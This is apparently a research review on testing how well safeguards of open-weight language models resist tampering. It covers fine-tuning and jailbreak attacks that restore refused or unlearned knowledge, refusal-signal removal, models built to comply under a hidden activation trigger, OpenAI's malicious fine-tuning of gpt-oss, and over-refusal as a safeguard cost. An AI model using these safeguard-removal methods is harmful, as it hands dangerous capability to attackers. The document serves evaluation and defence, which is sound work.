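Circuit breaking appeared to work almost perfectly when tested with prompts alone, but fine-tuning brought back nearly all the knowledge. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Che and colleagues describe all their fine-tuning runs as taking 16 steps or fewer, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps.

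The researchers treated the prompt attacks as stand-ins for attacks that a tester had not foreseen. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that its own staff on the project knew but the other researchers did not. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. A developer who wants a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract could therefore fine-tune the model and measure how much knowledge that recovers.

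The prediction was much weaker across subjects. Success on the public biosecurity questions did little to predict how models did on the Institute's private biology test. As with the unlearned models, fine-tuning usually did more damage to the refusal-trained models than the five prompt attacks did, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation. All 74 models descend from one eight-billion-parameter model, and most of the 65 unlearned models are earlier and later versions of one another, so they are far from independent tests.

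Che and colleagues used tampering attacks to predict prompt attacks, but evaluators of open-weight models also need to know whether tampering attacks predict other tampering attacks. Che and colleagues found that prompt attacks tended to succeed on the same models, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Fine-tuning attacks were less strongly correlated, even among themselves, so a safeguard that survives one kind of fine-tuning may still fail against another.

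### Which attacks a minimum suite needs

Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows in general which attacks a test needs and which are redundant. Che and colleagues partly answer this question. They ran eleven attacks on each model, and three numbers per model captured 89% of the variation in the results, so many of the attacks evidently measure much the same thing.

Three attacks may still not be enough, because the calculation captures typical patterns and safeguards usually fail in unusual ways. An attack that has no effect on 64 models but defeats the safeguards on the 65th adds little to the overall variation, yet it is the only attack that matters to whoever releases that model. When Che and colleagues looked for the three attacks that best predicted the worst result from prompt-based attacks, the five best combinations all included at least one tampering attack, and most mixed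 different types.

A standards body could choose a suite of attacks by testing candidates on a varied set of models and defences. It would start with the attack that does the most damage across the set, then repeatedly add the one that most raises the worst-case scores, stopping when no remaining attack would raise any model's score by more than a small agreed amount. It would have to repeat the exercise as new defences appeared, since developers will build defences against whatever is in the suite.

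On current evidence, the result would probably include full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning on harmful data, at least one form of jailbreak-tuning, and fine-tuning on harmless data. It would also need the common compressed versions of each model and attacks that involve no training, such as those in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*. The nine attacks in TamperBench's main results don't include removing the refusal signal or writing the opening of the model's reply.

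The suite also has to specify what the search may vary. In a side experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Hossain and colleagues found no stronger attack when they let the search choose among three training algorithms instead of one. They did find stronger attacks when they raised the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, which increased the best harmfulness scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7. Yet their main tests fixed both the content of the data and its amount, at 1,350 examples per attack. Casper and colleagues cite a series of papers in which the choice of fine-tuning data had a large effect. A standard would do better to use trials on two or three different datasets than on a second training algorithm.

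### Luck in training and luck in scoring

In the re-tests of TAR, repeat runs of one attack gave very different results even with the settings fixed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the same kind of variation after harmless fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on two harmless datasets, repeating each run with five random seeds. They then gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

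They also gave the same model the same requests five times. The scores still varied, because language models normally generate text with some randomness. In one example, a model scolded the user for a racist request in one run and fulfilled it in another.

These two kinds of luck should be treated differently, because a lucky training run produces a model that really is more harmful, while a lucky score only makes the model look more harmful. But when a sweep reports the highest of many scores, both can raise the result. Suppose all 40 altered models have a true harmfulness of 0.80, and measurement adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 40 scores will be about 0.84 on average, purely because of measurement error.

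Testers can separate the two by rescoring the winning model several times on requests the search did not use. They should then repeat the winning attack with at least five new seeds and report the spread as well as the worst run. This takes little compute compared with the sweep. Hossain and colleagues report no such repeats, so readers shouldn't make much of small differences in their results, such as 0.87 for CRL's worst case and 0.88 for the undefended model. But errors of this size cannot explain why every model exceeded 0.74.

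Repeating runs uses budget that could go to testing more models or attacks. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single runs on five models against five runs on one model. A standard can avoid most of this conflict by using single runs for the search, then repeating the few attacks that did best. An attack that fails erratically, as some did against TAR, is also worth repeating.

### Adapted attacks and secret ones

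A general sweep can miss the one setting that a particular defence is sensitive to. Qi and colleagues made their attacks on TAR reliable by starting with smaller steps. TamperBench's software supports this, but Hossain and colleagues didn't include it in their search. Some of TAR's remaining advantage in their results may come from this omission.

After the standard suite, someone who understands the defence should spend a fixed amount of time trying to break it. They would look at how training behaves in the first steps, work out what the designers assumed about the attacker, and build an attack that violates that assumption. A standard can't prescribe the attack, but it can set the hours and the tester's access to the training code, and require a written account of what they tried. This is the least repeatable part of the test, since two experts will have different ideas, but leaving it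 out would favour defences with unusual weaknesses.

Once a suite of attacks is public, developers can train against it, and a good score will then show only that the defence handles that suite. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that TAR's resistance varied against some learning rates outside the range used in its training. Testers therefore need to keep some attacks secret from developers. Che and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute used a workable arrangement, in which one group held the attack and another built and tested the models without knowing what it was.

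If testers keep an attack secret, outsiders can't repeat the test to check the result. A standards body could limit this problem by publishing each secret attack after a year or so and replacing it with a new one. Developers could then see why earlier safeguards had failed, and researchers could check the testers' work.

### Who pays for the search

When a 40-trial sweep produces one successful model, whether the other 39 trials should count towards the attacker's budget depends on which attacker the test represents.

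The cost of a sweep hardly matters for a small model. At the speeds and prices assumed in the previous section, the longest runs in TamperBench's sweep, 1,024 steps of 16 examples with 2,048 tokens each, would each cost about $3.40 on a model with eight billion parameters. Forty of them would cost about $134, and all eight swept attacks about $1,070, excluding scoring. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 40 runs would cost almost $1,200 per attack. For the largest open-weight models the cost would be far higher, and an attacker who could afford one run might not be able to afford 40.

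Counting all the trials toward every attacker's budget would still overstate the resources needed. An attacker can search on a smaller model from the same family and run only the best few settings on the large one, though testers would have to measure how well settings carry over. Later attackers can also skip the search by copying published settings.

However, a developer should not be allowed to stop the search early on the grounds that a real attacker would have run out of money. Forty failed trials are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If 5% of the possible settings would work and testers chose 40 at random, the chance of missing every working setting would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If only 2% would work, the chance would be 45%. A guided search should do better, but only if the failed trials indicate which settings to try next.

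Hossain and colleagues suggest that a model's average score across attacks reflects how much searching an attacker might need. The average is a rough guide at best, because each score in it is the best of up to 40 trials, whether that trial came first or last. A better record would show, after each trial, the total effort so far and the highest harmfulness found within the limit on lost ability. A standard could then cap the effort per run, set a minimum number of runs even if the early ones fail, and require testers to report the effort for the whole search separately from the effort for the run that found the strongest attack.

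## What counts as harm, and what the safeguard costs

Testers searching for the strongest attack keep the altered model with the highest harm score, so their result depends on how well that score measures harm. They can measure harm at several points between a model's reply and a real-world injury. The table lists five outcomes, starting with the one furthest from real harm.

| Outcome | How testers score it | How it can mislead |
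|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | A person or a second model marks each reply as a refusal or not | Nonsense can count as compliance |
| Quality of harmful answers | A judge rates how specific and convincing each answer is | A convincing answer may be wrong |
| Hazardous knowledge | The model answers multiple-choice questions on a dangerous subject | The model may refuse to use what it knows, or be unable to apply it |
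| Success on dangerous tasks | Experts or software check a finished piece of work | A safe stand-in may be easier than the real task |
| Help to real people | A trial compares people who have the model with people who don't | Trials are slow, and often too small to detect an effect |

The first three measures are quick enough to repeat after each of hundreds of attacks. The last two give better evidence of danger but can take months. Testers need more than one measure, because a model can comply with a request but give a useless answer, or refuse even though it still has the knowledge.

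### Refusals and the quality of answers

A refusal rate depends on how testers count replies that are neither refusals nor answers. For each of several models, Hossain and colleagues read ten replies to harmful requests. Before any attack, the post-trained Qwen3-4B refused five of the ten requests and gave incoherent replies to the other five. Counting every reply except refusals as compliance would have given the model a 50% compliance rate, although it answered none of the requests. The Llama 3 8B base model refused none of its ten requests, but in six cases it only continued the user's text.

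StrongREJECT, the harmfulness measure in TamperBench, deals with this by grading the answers as well. A language model judges whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing it is. These three ratings combine into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful. Specific, convincing answers score higher than refusals or vague answers.

The separate ratings are often more informative than the total. Small models, for example, scored lower mostly because their answers were poorer. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model refused 12% of requests, close to the 10% refused by the eight-billion-parameter one. The ready-made TAR model still refused 38% after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. TAR therefore preserved some refusals, but they were hard to see in the total because the model's general ability was low.

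The choice of judge can change the conclusion. Hossain and colleagues scored their models with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model following written grading rules, and again with a smaller model trained to reproduce such scores. Under malicious attacks, the models with and without the CRL defence both averaged 0.85 with the first judge. With the second, the defended model averaged 0.70 and the undefended one 0.76. A developer who picked the judge after seeing both results could report either "no effect" or "a modest improvement". A standard should name the judge and its exact version in advance, and require people to check a sample of its scores.

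The set of requests matters too. Hossain and colleagues took six models, put each through eight attacks, and recorded how far each attack moved several safety measures. They then compared StrongREJECT with the others by rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the changes in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated:

| Measure compared with StrongREJECT | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours | 0.71 |
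| The compliance questions from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* | 0.66 |
| Policy-Eval, which grades replies against companies' usage policies | 0.54 |

The measures rank attacks in broadly similar order of damage, but not similar enough for one measure to replace another. One ranking accounts for 50% of the variation in the other at a correlation of 0.71, and only 29% at 0.54 (the square of the correlation in each case). Two defences with similar StrongREJECT scores could easily rank in the opposite order on Policy-Eval. A standard could reasonably have evaluators use one measure to guide the search for attacks, then score the strongest few on at least one other.

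None of these measures checks whether the instructions would work. StrongREJECT rates how convincing an answer is, and a fluent model can write convincing instructions for a procedure that would fail.

### Knowledge, and the gap a safeguard covers

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP check answers against known facts. Their questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them, and testers can avoid the remaining refusals by recording the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. This method works well for refusal-trained models, whose knowledge is intact, but it worked badly for the first TAR model, whose answers looked like guesses until Qi and colleagues had it respond in full sentences.

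*The Safety Gap Toolkit* combines knowledge with compliance. Its designers would have preferred to use realistic dangerous requests with answers checked by experts, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They use a substitute instead:

effective dangerous capability = knowledge score × compliance rate

The safety gap is this figure for a model with its safeguards removed, minus the figure for the model as released. The knowledge score comes from WMDP. The compliance rate comes from 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The team generated these requests with a language model because existing sets mostly cover ordinary crime.

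They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed safeguards in two ways, by fine-tuning and by taking out the signal associated with refusing. The following figures are for biology in the Llama models, before and after fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples. The last three columns are products and differences of the team's published scores:

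| Parameters | Knowledge after | Compliance before | Compliance after | Capability before | Capability after | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

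When the team removed the safeguards, the models' knowledge barely changed, but their compliance rose steeply. A developer who tested only the released models would have found the 405-billion-parameter model about as safe as the smallest one, but the version without safeguards scored twice as high.

The researchers conclude that the gap widens with model size. That is the overall trend in both families, but in the table the 70-billion-parameter model has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one because it refused less to begin with. Differences in refusal also explain much of the trend in the Qwen family. With the refusal signal removed, the capability figure rose fairly modestly, from 0.60 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.82 for the 72-billion one. The gap grew from 0.10 to 0.65, mainly because the larger model refused far more often as released.

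The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of biology requests before harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuning lowered both its compliance, to 51%, and its knowledge score, so its gap was negative. A small gap can therefore mean that a safeguard is hard to remove, that the model knows little, or that it had hardly any safeguard to remove. A developer could also shrink the gap by training the model to refuse less. The model's capability after removal matters most for a release decision. The gap mainly shows how much ordinary safety tests would have understated that capability.

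The product of the knowledge and compliance scores has other weaknesses. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP, so a model that knew nothing but complied with everything would get 0.25. The two scores come from different questions, and the researchers warn that the product may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Fine-tuning damaged the models' written answers without affecting their multiple-choice scores. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the quality of answers to trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%, while its biology score stayed at 73%. Removing the refusal signal left both almost unchanged, so the two stripped versions differed in usefulness even where their knowledge scores matched.

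The team also found that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. After they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on 50 examples with safe answers, many of which were explicit refusals of harmful requests, its compliance with dangerous biology requests still rose from 0% to 74%.

### What output tests miss before an attack

All these measures describe a model's present state, but two models in the same state can require very different amounts of change to become harmful. To demonstrate this, Jiang and colleagues trained their fragile models to refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply when someone adds a small, fixed change to the activations at one middle layer.

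The fragile models passed the refusal test and the activation detector mentioned earlier. Other checks that a careful outside tester might run also failed to identify them. The models' rates of answering harmless requests and of refusing too often changed by at most four percentage points. Jailbreaks worked better on the fragile Llama model and worse on the fragile Gemma one, so jailbreak success was not a consistent warning sign.

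Small changes to the models' activations did distinguish the fragile models from the originals. When the researchers searched for the most damaging change within a strict size limit, the fragile models complied with 54% to 86% of harmful requests, and the originals with 3% to 48%. Random changes of the same size produced compliance of 12% or less, so general disturbance of the models did not cause the effect.

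The researchers still judged success by reading the models' replies. What made the difference was that they altered the models first.

### From answers to tasks

A test of task success checks whether what the model produces works. In cybersecurity, testers can build a practice network and see whether the model breaks into it. In biology, the last steps take place in a laboratory, so testers usually grade a written plan or a set of troubleshooting answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models already outperform experts on some of these written tests. The tests leave out manual skill, long projects, and whether a beginner would know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

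Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial to test whether such scores translate into practical help. No other public evidence on this question comes closer to real harm. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

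The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with language models managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The other results slightly favoured the group with language models. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a language model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

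People's experience with the models helps explain the weak effect. On DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with access to the models placed their first orders sooner than people without access, but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A grader who scored the models' advice on how specific and convincing it was could have rated much of it highly.

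### What the trial leaves open

So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison is inconclusive. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

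The models are also out of date. For most of the trial, participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since later models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so the trial didn't test whether anyone could carry out a whole project. It included no trained biologists, who might get more from the same advice.

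It also did not test a safeguard. To measure what a safeguard prevents, researchers would need to compare a group using the model as released, a group using a copy with the safeguard removed, and a group using neither. The difference in results between the first two groups would be the safety gap measured in people. No developer could repeat this for every release, but one such trial could show which of the cheaper measures best predicts practical help, and a standard could then rely on that measure with more confidence.

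### The cost to legitimate users

A safeguard also makes a model less useful to people who mean no harm, partly by reducing its general ability. The TAR model, for example, could hardly do school mathematics. Testing every ability after every attack would be expensive, so testers need to know which scores can stand in for others. In Hossain and colleagues' 48 combinations of model and attack, general knowledge scores on MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10% in 28. In 79% to 89% of those cases, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming fell by at least as much. MMLU-Pro is therefore a fair quick check of those abilities. But its scores showed no relation to those on a test of biology research skills, which a biosecurity safeguard is most likely to damage.

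Testers also need to run a control to find out whether a loss of capability comes from the safeguard's method or from how it was tuned. CTRL, a defence that rewrites its training data into safer forms, cut the MMLU-Pro score of Llama 3 8B Instruct to 8%. Hossain and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on the same data without the rewriting, and it scored 3%. The data or the training settings evidently caused the loss, so the method might still work with better choices.

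Safeguards can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests, but it also refuses to tell a nurse what dose of a drug is fatal. XSTest, one of the tests in TamperBench, measures over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck computer program. Testers should report the refusal rate on harmless requests next to the rate on harmful ones. If a defence raises the harmful rate from 80% to 95% and the harmless rate from 10% to 40%, refusals of harmless requests have risen twice as much, by 30 percentage points compared with 15.

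Besides reducing general ability and causing over-refusal in the model as released, a safeguard can make harmless fine-tuning less effective. This matters because people who download an open-weight model often want to adapt it. T-Vaccine shows why testers have to measure fine-tuning separately from the released model's behaviour. Its designers judged its effect on ordinary use by the model's performance after fine-tuning on new tasks. When Hossain and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct with this defence before any such fine-tuning, it refused too often, answered wrongly when it did reply, and scored 7% on MMLU-Pro.

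### Four conditions for an immunized model

Domenic Rosati and colleagues consider benefits and costs together in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). They call a model immunized if it meets four conditions, the last of which is optional.

**Resistance** means that harmful training does not make the model too harmful. The developer chooses a harmfulness measure f and a limit φ. With strong resistance, the model never crosses the limit:

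f(M*ₜ) ≤ φ for every number of training steps t

Here M*ₜ is the defended model after t steps of the attack. With weak resistance, the model may eventually cross the limit, but only after more steps than the attacker's budget allows.

**Stability** means that the defended model does about as well on harmless tasks as the original:

g(M*) ≈ g(M)

Here g measures ability, and neither model has had any further training. The defence should also not make the model easier to jailbreak.

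**Generalization** means the defence works against harmful examples its designers did not use. This is easier to achieve when the attacker's examples concern the same kind of harm as the designers' examples, such as toxic text, than when they concern a different kind.

**Trainability** means that the defended model can learn a harmless task about as well as the original, in a similar number of steps. If the original reaches 70% on a new task after 200 steps, a defended model that reaches 70% after 220 probably passes, and one that needs 2,000 fails. The model has to do badly at the task at first, since otherwise there is nothing to learn and any defence would pass.

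The paper recommends setting φ at the harmfulness of the ordinary safety-trained model before any attack. By that rule, all 21 models in TamperBench's main comparison fail, because at least one attack made each far more harmful than it was at release. The paper also considers a lower bar, under which a defended model only has to be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. TAR clears this lower bar, which the paper accepts as a first research goal, but the paper does not consider clearing it a real defence.

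### A safeguard that ruins all training

Since trainability is optional, a safeguard could in principle qualify by ruining the model whenever anyone trains it for any purpose. SpecDef, which Rosati and colleagues designed to slow training on every kind of data, comes close to this at its strongest settings.

A model that fine-tuning reduces to nonsense passes on stability, because the released version gives the same answers as the original. It passes on resistance to an attacker who fine-tunes in the usual way, because its nonsense output never becomes usefully harmful. It also passes on generalization, because the defence works the same way whatever the data contain. It fails only on trainability, and the conditions, read literally, would count it as immunized against ordinary fine-tuning.

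The verdict changes once the attacker can alter the model's structure, as the 2024 paper assumes anyone with the weights can. The paper also says designers should test their defence against attacks built around it. Adding a few layers is enough to undo SpecDef's stretching, so SpecDef also loses its resistance unless the attacker lacks the resources for the larger model.

Other definitions would exclude this kind of safeguard from the start. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) requires that fine-tuning be hard on the harmful task but not on others, though its mathematical analysis focuses on simple linear models. It tries to achieve this through the condition number, the ratio of the sharpest to the gentlest curvature of the model's error. A high ratio slows training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues that a high ratio is not enough, because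 the error can still fall quickly where the slope is steep. Its method also tries to make the error on harmful tasks nearly flat around the released model. The paper reports that the model largely keeps its usefulness and can still learn harmless tasks.

One argument for leaving trainability optional is that some users don't need it. A hospital that only wants to run a model privately loses nothing if nobody can retrain it, and may be better off with such a model than with one it can't download at all. But a safeguard that slows all training puts most of its cost on legitimate users. If it makes every job ten times as expensive, an attacker whose job would have cost $100 pays an extra $900 once and can share the result, while a thousand businesses with jobs of the same size pay an extra $900,000 between them. According to the 2024 paper, people with harmless projects would also press for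 ways to undo such a defence, and attackers could use anything they published. A standard could permit these safeguards, but it should require developers to label the model as unsuitable for fine-tuning and should give them no credit for trainability.

Selective defences try to avoid the problem. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes a model that loses its abilities under harmful fine-tuning, following Henderson and colleagues' idea of a model that remains easy to train for harmless purposes. Such a defence has to distinguish harmful training from harmless training, and the results above suggest this is difficult, since fifty examples with safe answers undid most of the refusals in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. An attacker can use harmless-looking data to get past a defence that allows all harmless-looking training, but blocking that training would also stop honest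 users from adapting the model.

Ideally, a defended model would learn a new task without regaining the harmful behaviour, and testers can check for this directly. They would fine-tune the defended and original models on the same realistic, harmless tasks, then record how much each model improved and how harmful it became. Developers would need to report both results, because the safeguard could fail accidentally during harmless fine-tuning or make the model impossible to adapt.

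## Added risk compared with other available models

Suppose removing a model's safeguard costs an attacker $5,000, and outside testers confirm the figure. The safeguard still prevents very little if an equally capable model, already stripped of its refusals, is free to download. A tampering score describes one model, but an attacker can choose among all the models and tools available. Testers therefore need to compare the attacker's best option before and after the release:

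added capability = B(with the release) − B(without it)

Here B is the highest score an attacker with a given budget can reach on a set of dangerous tasks, using any model or tool. Suppose the best existing open model scores 45 out of 100 once stripped, and the new model scores 60 after the $5,000 attack. The release adds nothing for an attacker with $100 and 15 points for an attacker with $10,000. If the richer attacker publishes the stripped copy, the release adds 15 points for everyone.

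### What marginal risk covers

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
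2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, criminals already write fraudulent emails by hand and with closed models, and spam filters already catch many of them. An open model that writes more fluent emails adds risk only if more of them get through and more people lose money. Even then, the filters might adapt within weeks. A tampering test would show that the model writes the emails when asked, which is a small part of the fourth step.

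Kapoor and colleagues found that research on misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. Earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps under different assumptions. In 2026, Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still didn't compare models systematically with what was already available.

### Choosing the baselines

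A test should include at least these baselines:

- web search and other ordinary tools, without a language model;
- the strongest existing open-weight models, with their safeguards removed;
- the closed models that an attacker could realistically use;
- the same new model without the safeguard.

The last one measures what the safeguard contributes. The others measure what the release adds.

Testers are most likely to skip the web search baseline, because it requires recruiting people to do the tasks. In the laboratory trial described earlier, the group with only internet access provided this baseline. Without that group, a reader might have credited the models with every success.

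Testers need to modify and equip existing open models the same way they do the new one. If they remove safeguards only from the new model, the others will refuse many of the harmful requests, and the new model will look unusually dangerous. If they give only the new model a web browser, they can't tell how much of its lead comes from the browser.

Closed models are harder to use as baselines. Testing them with their refusals intact understates what a skilled attacker can get, while testing an internal copy without refusals overstates it. The wide range of jailbreak costs on FAR.AI's leaderboard suggests that the difference varies from model to model. A standard could require both scores and an estimate of the jailbreak cost. It should also give less weight to closed baselines than to open ones, since a company can still fix or withdraw a closed model.

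### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) examined what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. It introduced malicious fine-tuning, in which a developer tries to make its own model as capable as possible in a dangerous field before releasing it. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two gpt-oss models.

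The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's most effective methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Mild tuning reduced refusals to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. The team then trained it separately for biology and for cybersecurity.

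For biology, the model learned to search the web while working on specialist problems, including finding errors in laboratory procedures. The team compared it with OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and with three open ones: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. These were leading models in mid-2025 and are well out of date now. The results on the team's four main tests were:

| Test | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models of 2025 |
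|---|---:|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats (Gryphon Free Response) | 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Problems in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Clearly higher |

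The ordinary gpt-oss scored about 0% on the long-answer test because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline, but it still scored below the experts at finding errors in procedures. The team attributed most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of the browser.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included.

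For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, which also included five simulated computer networks. The training raised the professional-level score by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model broke through any of the networks without hints.

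Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons for the small effect. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Other ways of drawing out its abilities added no more than four percentage points.

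An attacker could also keep trying. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both fields. In biology, "High" means that a model meaningfully helps novices create known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was less capable than o3 on average, and the team concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

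The team did not claim to have settled the overall risk, which OpenAI judges from threat models and available safeguards as well as test scores. They also did not claim to have found the model's limit. Their training data was fairly small, their software tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by restoring knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

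The choice of baselines affected the estimate of added risk in both directions. The team maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated the other open models and overestimated what gpt-oss added beyond them, which errs on the side of caution. The comparison with o3 is less cautious. For biology, the team used an internal version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what an attacker could get through jailbreaks. The public didn't have access to that version, so a slightly weaker open model could still give attackers something new.

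For cybersecurity, o3 was the only other model tested. The results are evidence that gpt-oss had limited cybersecurity abilities, but they don't measure how much risk it added beyond that of other open models.

The findings also apply only to the time they were made. The team judged the leading systems of 2025 to be well below the level of expert hackers. By July 2026, Thinking Machines was citing Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks without human guidance. A developer releasing a model now would have to repeat the comparison with current models.

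### How the Inkling assessment differed

The July 2026 assessment of Inkling, described earlier, relied partly on copies trained to comply with harmful requests, which Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls "refusal-suppressed variants". This training corresponds to the first stage of OpenAI's procedure. OpenAI then trained its model to be better at the dangerous tasks, which is closer to what a well-funded attacker might do. Suppressing refusals alone is a more realistic test of what most people would get by downloading a copy with its safeguards removed.

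Thinking Machines also gave outside testers a larger role. FAR.AI tested for dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and conversations with vulnerable users.

Thinking Machines' staff also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make existing harmful capabilities meaningfully easier to use. The company did not consider it enough to show that the model did not advance the most dangerous capabilities available.

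The published scores for ordinary tasks partly support the company's conclusion. The model card compares Inkling with five other open models, and at least one of them beat it on each of the 18 general-ability tests that include any of their scores. On audio, however, Inkling beat another open model, MiMo V2.5, on all three tests reported in Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), published two weeks later. The widest gap was 56.6% to 30.4%. Understanding speech is not dangerous in itself, but text-only testing would miss any harm that depends on it. The company did include audio in its internal safety tests.

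Neither card gives scores for chemical, biological or cyber capabilities. In both, the company concludes that the models posed no risk of "material uplift" beyond what other open models offered, but readers can't tell how large a difference it would have considered material. OpenAI's paper gives its scores with margins of error, so outsiders could disagree with the company's judgement. A standard should require developers to decide before testing how large a difference would be material, and to publish enough of the comparison for others to check it.

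### A safe release can have a useless safeguard

Both companies mainly tested the worst case, meaning what the model could do once someone had removed its safeguards. A test of the safeguard's effect would instead put two versions of the model through the same attack, one with the safeguard and one without it. Consider two invented models, scored out of 100 on dangerous tasks:

| | Model P | Model Q |
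|---|---:|---:|
| As released | 4 | 4 |
| With the safeguard, after attack | 42 | 55 |
| Without the safeguard, after the same attack | 43 | 75 |
| Best existing open model, after attack | 45 | 45 |
| **Added capability** | **0** | **10** |
| **Reduction due to the safeguard** | **1** | **20** |

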